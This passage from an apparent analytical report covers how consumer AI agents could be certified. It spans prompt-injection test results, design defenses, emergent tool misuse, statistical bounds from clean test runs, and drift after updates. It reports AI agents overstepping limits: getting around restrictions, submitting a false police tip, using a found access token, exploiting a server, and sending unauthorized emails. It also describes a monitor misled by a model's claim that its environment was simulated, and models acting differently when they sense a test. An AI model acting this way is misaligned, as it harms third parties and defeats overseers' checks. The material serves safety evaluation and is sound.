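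An attack's success also depends on the malicious task. NIST tested five tasks separately, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates varied widely. Attacks often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, while attempts to steal a large amount of data worked much less often. If a provider trained its agent to stop sending harmless emails to strangers, the average would fall, but the user would be no better protected against theft. A tester of the shopping agent should therefore report separate rates for leaked mail and unwanted purchases.

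### Five results for one model

The 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 gives results from several tests. In the table, "extra safeguards" are Anthropic's defenses outside the model. They always include probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also include a check on the actions the model requests.

| Test | Attacks | Success without extra safeguards | Success with them |
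|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tools and screen control, 37 scenarios | Chosen from public competitions | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Screen control, 14 scenarios | An automated attacker, trained on the same scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Developed against an older Claude model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | An automated attacker, trained on the same scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% |
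| Coding, the same 40 scenarios | A stronger version of that attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

A provider could truthfully report either 0% or 57%. The most striking difference is between the last two rows, where only the attacker changed. The same change raised the figure for Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, from 2.68% to 90.93%. NIST's lesson from early 2025 still seems to hold, although the models are far better.

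Anthropic argues that the coding results overstate the risk. The attacker had practiced on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. This argument is good when applied to an agent that one company has built for itself, but weaker for a consumer agent, because an attacker can install the same app and practice on their own account for as long as they like.

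The 0% in the browser test is encouraging, but testers developed those attacks against an older model and reused them, so nobody was adjusting them to get past the new model or its safeguards. The test also ran inside Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's own products. A small company that built the shopping agent on the same model but with its own harness couldn't assume it would get the same result.

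Tests of one model can partly measure another, because Anthropic's filters for dangerous cyber or biology requests can pass a request that triggers them to an earlier model. In the first coding test, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and no attack succeeded on those. In the test with the stronger attacker, it answered 2,826 requests itself, again without a successful attack.

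So the 57% mostly reflects a weakness of Opus 4.8, but it is still the right figure for someone who uses the product, because a successful attack benefits the attacker no matter which model answers. A certificate would have to list every model that can answer, not just Fable 5.1, and the conditions under which each one does.

### Comparing different companies' models

The first row of the table comes from a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, which created it with the UK and US government institutes and several model developers. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks that had worked on many models. After 15 attempts, an attacker had succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. These differences suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal.

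Even so, the figures depend on which attacks the benchmark includes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Opus 5's system card, which reports that attacks on the model had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts. The later system card for Fable 5.1 gives 4.8% for Opus 5. Between the two cards, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. If certification had required a rate below 3%, Opus 5 would have passed on the earlier version and failed on the later one.

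OpenAI's figures matter more directly to consumers, because its GPT-6 Astra model powers Dots. OpenAI trains the model against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that looks for text the model will wrongly obey. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to instructions hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. But the test also uses GPT-Red, so it may not show how well the model would resist an attacker with a different style.

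OpenAI also stopped using two older prompt injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. A certifier would also have to retire tests from time to time as they became too easy. Otherwise every new agent would pass, and buyers would learn nothing from the certificate.

Public competitions avoid some of these problems because many people with different ideas try to break the same models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model.

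That averages more than 19,000 attempts per model, compared with the "thousands" of simulated attacks per quarter that LRQA describes for AIUC-1. A model could well pass a quarterly test and still have a weakness that a larger crowd would find.

NIST also found from the competition that attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. Testers on a limited budget should therefore start with attacks that have worked on a strong model, because resisting attacks that have worked only on weak models is little evidence that an agent is secure.

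### What repetition does to a low rate

A low success rate can still be a problem if the attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the formula for harmful errands applies too. At 0.5% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a success rate of about one in 10,000 per attempt.

The formula can be checked against several tests that measured the results of repeated attempts. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the other two from the Fable 5.1 system card.

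| Model | Attempts | Success on one attempt | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control | 200 | 17.8% | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The formula predicts too much success in every row, probably because the scenarios aren't equally hard. If an attack never works in nine of ten scenarios and works 5% of the time in the tenth, the average rate is 0.5%, as before. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in the tenth, so the measured rate will be about 10% rather than the 39% the formula predicts.

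A low average success rate can still hide a few situations in which an attacker who keeps trying nearly always succeeds. If one of those situations is common, such as the agent reading a shipping notice, many users will be exposed to it. A test report should therefore also give the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Against Fable 5.1's safeguards, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 12.80% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

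Attackers can also send one email to each of many users instead of 100 emails to one person. If a hostile email works 0.1% of the time and a criminal sends it to a million users of the same agent, it will succeed 1,000 times on average. A limit on repeated attempts per user wouldn't prevent this, because each user receives only one email.

### Training the model or restricting the design

Developers can train a model to resist prompt injection, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. The results show that this makes attacks less likely to succeed, and the agent can still do everything it could do before. But training does not guarantee that an attack will fail. Testers can report only how the model did against the attacks they tried, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI has said prompt injection may never be fully solved.

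Dehghantanha recommends that whoever runs an agent assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The developer then has to design the rest of the system so that obeying the instruction does little harm. A notice in the US Federal Register (2026) lists methods that organizations already use, including "least privilege", or giving each part of a system only the access it needs.

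For the shopping agent, a simple version would let it read mail but open only the websites of ten stores. The line in the stranger's email could still fool the model, but the harness would refuse to open the stranger's website. The user could no longer use the agent to shop at any other store.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) proposes a more flexible design called CaMeL, which uses two models and a piece of ordinary software. An agent built this way might get the request from the first example, to order the same water filter as last time if it costs less than $40.

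1. The planning model sees the user's request but none of the mail or web pages. It writes a short program: find the last receipt, get the product's name from it, look up the price, and buy the product if the price is under $40.
2. The reading model extracts the product's name from the receipt. It has no tools, so it can't send or buy anything.
3. The ordinary software runs the program. It keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and checks these against written rules before every tool call.

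If the search returns the stranger's email, only the reading model receives the hidden line. The line may mislead that model, but the worst result is a wrong product name. The program has no step that opens the bank statement, and nothing in the email can add one. Even if the user's request did involve the statement, a rule could stop the software from sending it to a website the user hadn't chosen.

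Training can't give this kind of guarantee, which holds even if the reading model follows every hostile instruction it reads. The guarantee depends on the software working correctly and on someone having written good rules. Even then, a stranger could send a fake receipt for an overpriced $39 filter, and the agent might buy it, because the program is written to buy whatever is on the receipt. An email summary could be false for the same reason.

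With CaMeL, an agent can do less. It completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo's tests, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense. It has the most trouble with requests where the plan depends on what a message says, such as "read my landlord's email and do what she asks". The planning model can't write the program without reading the email, and if it reads the email, the guarantee no longer holds. People may want a personal agent for exactly this kind of errand.

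A later paper, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025), describes six designs that make other compromises. All six follow the principle that after a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. Some are much stricter than CaMeL. In the strictest, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. That might be fine for an agent that only reorders household supplies, but such an agent couldn't compare two filters by reading their descriptions.

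### What an auditor can check after all

These designs let a static audit identify some of the damage a prompt injection could do. The hostile email appears only when the agent runs, but the routes it would have to use are part of the product. An auditor can read the code that runs the plan, list the rules, and look for any way that text from the mailbox could reach an outside website.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" (2025) is a rule of thumb that gives auditors a quick first check. Unless a person supervises it, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The shopping agent has all three, so an auditor would know to look closely at how its developer keeps them apart.

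The closer look is difficult even if the agent can open only the ten approved stores. If one of them lets customers post product reviews, a hostile email could tell the agent to paste the bank statement into a review, where anyone could read it. The auditor would have to consider what each store's website lets a visitor publish, and a store can add a review page after the audit. If the agent builds its own tools, as Muse does, the rules would also have to be in a part of the system that the agent can't rewrite. Otherwise, the auditor's findings could be out of date within a day.

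If the design holds up, the certificate for the shopping agent could make two kinds of statement. One would be that, in this version, no instruction in an email can make the agent send mailbox contents anywhere except to the approved stores, which can receive only the details needed for an order. An outsider could verify this by reading the code, and the statement wouldn't need a success rate.

The other statement would concern purchases. For these, the agent has to act on what it reads, and its design can't rule out a fake receipt or a dishonest product page. The certificate would therefore need to give the measured success rate of attacks, who wrote them, how many attempts the attackers had, and in how many scenarios they succeeded at least once. If the $200 limit is in the code, it would at least cap what a successful attack could cost in a month.

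## Harmful actions without an attacker, and how many tests reveal them

An agent that ignored every hostile email could still use its permitted tools in a way that hurts its user or a stranger, which is called emergent tool misuse. This involves no malicious file for a scanner to find and no hostile text for a tester to plant, so an assessor mostly has to run the agent on many ordinary errands and count how many go wrong.

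### How permitted tools do harm

The simplest cause of harm without an attacker is a vague request. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery. It ordered a dozen through Instacart for $31.43, including fees, without asking him, although OpenAI had said that Operator would get the user's confirmation before buying anything. Most people would take "find" to mean look, not buy. A $200 monthly spending limit would not have stopped the purchase.

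Agents can also do harm by getting around an obstacle. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models did this on other organizations' websites. Anthropic calls most of these behaviors "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

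In May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after practice versions of the site failed to load, according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). In another test, Claude Mythos 5 found an access token in the configuration file of a local government's map site and used it to request restricted data directly, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report.

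In a case that went further, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a scientific analysis that required a public tool on a university's server. When the tool returned an error, the model exploited a flaw in the server's software and ran its calculation there. Nobody had given it permission to do that, so this isn't strictly misuse of a permitted tool. But it started with an ordinary task and a tool that didn't work, which could also happen to a shopping agent. If the user's usual store were down, the agent might open an account in the user's name at another one.

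Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had, in rare instances, sent unauthorized emails to complete tasks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose the user asks whether a water filter fits their refrigerator. The agent finds the refrigerator's receipt in the mailbox, but the store's product page doesn't answer the question, so the agent asks it in the public comments and pastes in the receipt, including the user's name and home address. Testing the mailbox tool and the form-filling tool separately would reveal nothing wrong. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Component Testing* that agents' failures often come from the way the planner, memory, tools and people interact, so an assessor has to test whole errands.

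### The false police tip

In the best-known case in Anthropic's report, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On July 18, 2026, the model reached a page with a form for sending the Philadelphia police tips about an unsolved killing. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

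The instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions. They "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's account in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A person would probably count a false witness statement as destructive, but the word could also mean deleting or breaking something, which submitting a tip doesn't do.

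Banning all form submissions would have prevented the tip, but it would also stop a shopping agent from buying anything, because checkout requires submitting a form. A developer could instead list the stores where the agent may submit forms and have the harness enforce the list. The agent then couldn't submit a tip on the police site, but it could still post a made-up product review at an approved store.

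Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures in its report. As Park notes, the company also acknowledges that real users give ambiguous tasks every day. Someone who asks an agent to "sort out the filter situation" won't list the forbidden actions.

Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it on October 7, when Anthropic told them, and called the delay "unacceptable". Their system had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic says the cases in its report had minimal real-world impact. That seems a fair description of the outcome, but in this case the impact was limited by a spam filter, which *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026)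 credits with the "safety work".

A certifier should worry about the delay as much as the tip. Anthropic had a record of the run the whole time, but until September 28 it would have counted the run as harmless.

### Errands in an imitation world

Testing agents on the live web can harm people who never agreed to take part. Park explains that developers did it partly because searching for obscure information is hard to imitate offline, and partly because results on a public search benchmark are comparable only if everyone runs it the same way. After finding these cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

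The alternative is a simulated environment. For the shopping agent, testers would build a mailbox, several stores and a payment service that look real to the agent but don't connect to anything outside.

The testers would then need errands, ideally a random sample of what users have requested, taken with their consent and with private details replaced. If 30% of real errands are reorders and 2% are returns, the sample will have roughly those proportions. A new product has no such history, so the testers have to write the errands or generate them with a language model, and guess the proportions. They may also want extra runs of rare errands that could be expensive, such as canceling an insurance policy. They can correct for the extra runs by weighting each errand type's failure rate by its share of real use.

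Checking whether an errand succeeded is fairly easy. For example, testers can confirm that the agent ordered the right filter at the right price. To find side effects, they can save the state of the mailbox, stores and payment account before and after the errand, then list every difference. Ordering one filter should produce one order, one payment and one confirmation email. A second order, a deleted message or a new store account counts as a failure unless the errand called for it.

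This comparison misses some harms. An agent that orders 40 filters and cancels 39 can leave almost the right final state. An agent that types the user's medical condition into a store's search box may not change any saved record. Testers therefore also need the log of tool calls, and a person or another model to judge whether each call was appropriate.

A simulation also leaves out complications found in a real account. A simulated mailbox might hold 30 tidy messages, while a real one has 12 years of receipts and mail from two different people named Chris. Simulated stores don't run out of stock, add a fee on the last page or log the user out unless somebody programs them to. An agent's persistence becomes visible when it meets problems like these, as it did when the practice visa site failed to load. A simulated web would include a police tip form only if a tester thought to add one.

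Researchers can write scenarios to tempt an agent to misbehave. Anthropic has used them to study agents that altered records, hid a code change or coached a person to act on their behalf. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that people can set up such scenarios "so that they have a particular outcome". This is a good reason not to treat failure rates from these scenarios as estimates for everyday use. The scenarios can still show developers that a failure they hadn't considered is possible.

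Results for a single model show how much the choice of test matters. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports these three:

| Evidence about Mythos Preview | Its rate | An older Claude model |
|---|---|---|
| Test of reckless actions, all failures | 0.8% | 25.0% (Opus 4.5) |
| Destructive actions in coding sessions, after testers supplied the start of the model's output | 18–25% | 40–48% (Opus 4.6) |
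| Getting around restrictions, as found by monitoring | Less than 0.01% of completions | Not given |

Mythos Preview did much better than the older models in both tests. But its highest rate is more than a thousand times its lowest, and the rates have different denominators. A completion is one response from the model, and a single errand can take dozens. The same model ran its calculation on the university's server, so its 0.8% failure rate on a test of recklessness didn't mean it would stop at an error message.

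### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers run the shopping agent on 5,000 errands and find no harmful actions. The agent's true failure rate might be zero, but it might also be one in 10,000, because an agent with that rate would get through all 5,000 without a failure about 61% of the time.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

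(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 5,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.06%. If ten million users each gave the agent five errands a day, 0.06% of those 50 million daily errands would be 30,000. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of runs, and its last column is for the busy user with 1,825 errands a year.

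| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day in 50 million errands, at most | Busy user's yearly chance of at least one, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500,000 | Nearly 100% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 30,000 | 67% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 500 | 1.8% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 50 | 0.2% |

These figures are upper limits. The agent may fail far less often, but the test can't show that. A few thousand runs, roughly the scale of AIUC-1's quarterly simulations, would support a limit near the one in the second row. To support the claim that the agent makes an unrequested purchase on at most one in 100,000 errands, testers would need the 300,000 clean runs in the third row. If one run failed, the limit would rise to about 4.7/*n*, and they would need about 470,000 runs in total.

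A large company such as Meta or OpenAI could afford three million runs without much difficulty. If each simulated errand cost 20 cents in computing and took three minutes, the whole test would cost $600,000 and take about six days with 1,000 errands running at once. The small company behind the shopping agent might not be able to afford that, and it would have to pay again after any change big enough to make the old runs irrelevant.

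### When 5,000 runs count as 200

The rule of three assumes that each run is drawn independently from the errands people actually give the agent, but testers often repeat the same tasks. Anthropic, for example, runs each of its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, because a model handles the same task slightly differently each time. This is a good way to measure how often the model fails at that task, but it gives much less information about other tasks.

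The 5,000 clean runs might consist of 100 errands run 50 times each. If the agent handles a given errand either safely every time or unsafely every time, the 49 repeats add almost no information. The testers have then effectively checked only 100 errands, and the upper bound is about 3%, not 0.06%.

Most cases will fall in between. A standard correction from survey statistics treats *n* runs, with *m* runs per errand, as equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent runs. Here *ρ* measures how strongly the results of repeated runs resemble each other, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With 50 runs per errand and a *ρ* of 0.1, the 5,000 runs are equivalent to about 850 independent ones, and the bound is 0.35%. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 200, and the bound is 1.5%. Testers can't estimate *ρ* from a test with no failures, so they would do better to add new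 errands than to repeat the same ones.

Failures seem to cluster in certain kinds of task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its own tests and training for unauthorized access to outside systems, it found only the four serious incidents it already knew about. The two results aren't directly comparable, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Still, a behavior can be extremely rare across all of a model's work but common in one kind of task, which for a shopping agent might be returning a gift without a receipt.

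### Missing errands and unnoticed failures

Repeating a test doesn't reveal failures on errands the test leaves out. Suppose 1% of real errands are of a kind nobody thought to include, and the agent fails 10% of those. Those failures alone would amount to 0.1% of all errands, or 50,000 a day out of 50 million, even if the agent had passed three million test runs of everything else.

Anthropic ran into this problem with the four incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking exercises. The company writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" that misalignment this severe was present. Its tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no intended solution within the permitted area. Anthropic has since added one, but says that other gaps probably remain and that how to build tests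 that represent real use is an open research problem.

This calculation also holds only if testers recognize every failure that occurs. If their grading method catches a fraction *r* of the harmful runs (its recall), the upper bound becomes 3/(*r* × *n*), so catching only half doubles it. Testers can estimate *r* by adding known harmful runs to the logs and counting how many the grader catches. But this works only for kinds of harm they already know about, and before September 28 Anthropic might not have thought to include a false police tip.

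A model's own explanations can mislead the grader too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the harm as not real. The monitors caught the other incidents they were tested on.

### When the model recognizes the test

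Models sometimes write that a situation looks like a test. If an agent behaves more carefully when this happens, its test results will make it look safer than it is in real accounts. More runs won't fix this, since the same bias affects all of them.

After the UK exercise, Anthropic and the institute each replayed the incident with several models. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's newer models started the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubts that recognizing the test explains the difference. The institute says the lower rate could reflect either better alignment or awareness of being tested, because newer Anthropic models mention being evaluated far more often in its tests. Both views fit the published numbers, and a certifier who saw only the drop from 83% would probably be too confident in the newer models.

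Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, two newer models took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Each time, the newer models had first stated that the environment was simulated. They were right, so their actions may be weak evidence of what they would do in a real account. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 also stated that its environment was simulated, when it was actually on the real internet. When researchers replayed the incident with stronger hints that the setting was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

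Nobody can predict whether a household agent's recognizing the test would make the measured failure rate too low or too high. Testers can reduce the problem by making the simulation more convincing, for instance by basing its mailbox on a real one, with the owner's consent. They can also compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, although a model may not mention everything that affects its behavior.

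The most direct check is to compare test results with real use. A service that handles 50 million errands a day gets through three million in about an hour and a half. But any harm in those errands happens to real people, and the provider still has to notice it.

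## Changes after the certificate is issued

Suppose the shopping agent passes a long test in March and its maker gets a certificate. By June, the maker may have switched to a newer model, a store may have redesigned its checkout, and the agent may have saved 200 notes about its user. But the evidence for the certificate is still about the March version. Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Of the 262 papers on validating agents that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, 105 are mainly about how agents behave, and only 14 are about whether results stay valid over time.

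### Changes with and without a version number

Software engineers usually track changes with version numbers. But much of what determines an agent's behavior can change without a new version number, or with one that only the provider sees.

| What changes | Who changes it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app | The provider | A new version number in the app store |
| Skill | Its author | A new version and hash, if it comes from a registry |
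| Model | The model's developer | A new name, unless the developer keeps the old one |
| Harness and tools | The provider, or in Muse's case also the agent | Usually nothing |
| System instructions and reasoning settings | The provider | Usually nothing |
| Data that a skill or tool fetches | Whoever runs the other server | Nothing, unless they download it regularly |
| Stored memory | The agent and its user | Nothing, though the user may be able to read it |
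| Websites | Their owners | The current page |

Apple's rules against hidden features concern only the phone app. The product list behind the money-radar skill is an example of fetched data.

An agent can therefore get worse even though nobody has edited it. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that a non-engineer built for the legal department of a major aerospace company. When the agent began to handle sensitive work, someone asked how the department would find out if it stopped working correctly, and nobody knew. A household is even less likely to know, and it has no IT department to ask.

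### Harmless add-ons that became harmful

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, an add-on that lets AI agents send email. Its early versions did only that, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. An assessor could have correctly approved an earlier version, but anyone whose software updated automatically would have received the new one.

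This can also happen to an honest publisher. In December 2024, an attacker tricked an employee of Cyberhaven, a data security company, into granting access to the company's account in Google's extension store. The attacker then published a malicious version of Cyberhaven's browser extension, which had about 400,000 users, and browsers installed it as a routine update.

A certificate that named only the add-on would seem to cover the harmful version too. A certificate that named version 1.0.15 and gave its hash would not cover 1.0.16, and the harness could refuse to load the new version until someone had checked it.

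### Measured changes in models

Developers also change models, sometimes without changing the name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested a model that OpenAI offers to developers as "gpt-5-chat-latest". Another AI model played a user with delusions or conspiracy theories in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. In mid-August 2025, a test with the same opening prompts had found about ten times as many harmful behaviors, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful ones, such as pushing back. In early October, helpful behaviors outnumbered harmful ones by a similar factor. An older model, ChatGPT-4o, scored about the same both times, so a difference in procedure probably doesn't explain the reversal.

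That change was an improvement, but an assessor's August result would have been badly wrong by October. The word "latest" at least suggests that the model may change. A dated name should be more reliable, but even that may not guarantee that the model stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" as an evaluator and measured its influence on the preferences of a self-adapting agent. The study found a clear effect in all eight runs in May 2026 and none in eight identical runs in June, and it considers a silent update the only plausible explanation. That may be right, but an effect of exactly zero in every run could also come from a measurement fault, although the study checked the procedure and the model's name.

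*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a weaker case, in which database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. A model can give different answers to the same request, so a single failure is poor evidence that the model was updated.

When the name does change, the new model may be better or worse. *DelusionEval* (2026) found delusion-related behavior in 32.3% of cases for GPT-4 Turbo, about 50% for the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. An average across attack types can also hide a problem. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that text-only attacks succeeded 4% less often on newer GPT models, but attacks that also used images succeeded 18% more often. Shopping agents read both text and images on product pages.

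Changing a setting can have a similar effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a version trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan caused this drift deliberately, in a model far smaller than those behind Muse or Dots. Still, a provider might shorten an agent's reasoning to save money. A certificate should therefore specify the reasoning setting, and testers should test the agent with reasoning on and off.

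### Tying a certificate to a configuration

The assessor can write a manifest, a list of every part of the agent that was tested. For the shopping agent, it would include hashes of the harness, the system instructions and each skill, the dated name of the model, the reasoning setting, the tools and their permissions, and the $200 limit. The assessor then computes a hash of the whole list and puts that hash on the certificate. If the maker changed one word of the system instructions, the hash of the instructions would change, and so would the hash of the list.

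The app could compare the agent's current parts with the manifest and show whether the certificate still applies. If a user installed an unlisted skill, the app would show them that the certificate no longer covered their agent. This would not affect other users' certificates.

A matching hash shows only that a file is unchanged, not that it is safe. Someone also has to compute the hash from the file in use. An OpenClaw user who runs an open model at home can do this. With a hosted model, an outsider can only send and receive text. The provider could publish the hash of a model file, but an outsider could not confirm that its servers had loaded that file.

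Levy and Berger ran into this limit with an auditing tool they built as a custom version of ChatGPT. The platform doesn't let anyone export and inspect the full configuration, so their tool labels private settings "not externally verifiable" instead of guessing. A certificate for a cloud agent should label the agent's model similarly unless the assessor has access to the provider's servers, and perhaps even then, because the provider could change the model after the assessor leaves.

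Hashing doesn't suit stored memory, which differs between users and can change with every errand. The certificate could instead restrict what memory can affect. For example, the harness could ignore saved notes when it checks the spending limit. Testers could also run the same errands with different sets of notes.

### How many runs an update needs

A regression test compares the old and new versions of a product to see whether anything has got worse. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing the risks of AI systems, recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of tasks and a fresh one. The fixed set makes versions comparable, and the fresh set makes it harder for a provider to tune the agent to the test.

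*RADE* also defines drift as the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes. Suppose testers run 1,000 errands on both versions and record whether the agent buys, asks the user or declines. If the outcome differs on 30 errands, the drift is 3%. The testers can then examine those 30 errands, since the drift figure alone doesn't show whether the new version is worse. The measure would miss a change from buying the right filter to buying the wrong one, because both count as buying.

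Some of the 30 differences may be noise. According to Kaplan, a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found that the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. Kaplan therefore recommends a "null test", which compares two samples from the same version to see how much apparent drift comes from chance.

Now suppose the certified version fails on 1% of errands and the new version on 2%. Testers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). For failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs of each version is about

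*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With failure rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs of each version. The testers would expect 23 failures from the old version and 46 from the new one. Chance typically moves the difference between two such counts by about 8, so they could usually tell a gap of 23 from noise.

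The required number grows quickly as failures become rarer. The last column assumes 20 cents per simulated errand.

| Rise in the failure rate | Runs of each version | Cost of testing the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | $460 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | $4,700 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 235,000 | $47,000 |
| 0.001% to 0.002% | 2.35 million | $470,000 |

Even a small company could afford the testing in the first row every week. The last row shows the testing needed to notice if the rate of harmful errands doubled from one in 100,000. Doing that for every weekly update would cost about $24 million a year, even if the testers could keep reusing the old version's results. Providers will probably test weekly updates for common failures and have much weaker evidence about rare ones. AIUC-1 requires at least one round of outside tests every three months, which would cover about one weekly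 update in 13.

Testers can reduce these numbers by giving both versions the same errands and looking only at those where the results differ. In the best case, the new version fails every errand that the old one did, plus an equal number of others. About 800 errands would then be enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. The reduction is usually smaller, because a model can fail an errand once and pass it the next time.

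Frequent testing can cause false alarms. At the 5% level, a harmless update has about a 2.5% chance of seeming to raise the failure rate, so a provider with 52 harmless updates a year has about a 73% chance of at least one false alarm. The provider could repeat the test after an alarm.

Slow decline is harder to notice. If every weekly update multiplied the failure rate by 1.02, a rate of 1% would reach 2.8% after a year, but few comparisons with the previous week's version would detect the increase. Testers should therefore also compare each update with the certified version.

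### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical software have a similar problem in the United States, where they generally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This requirement is awkward for a program that improves whenever its maker retrains it on more data.

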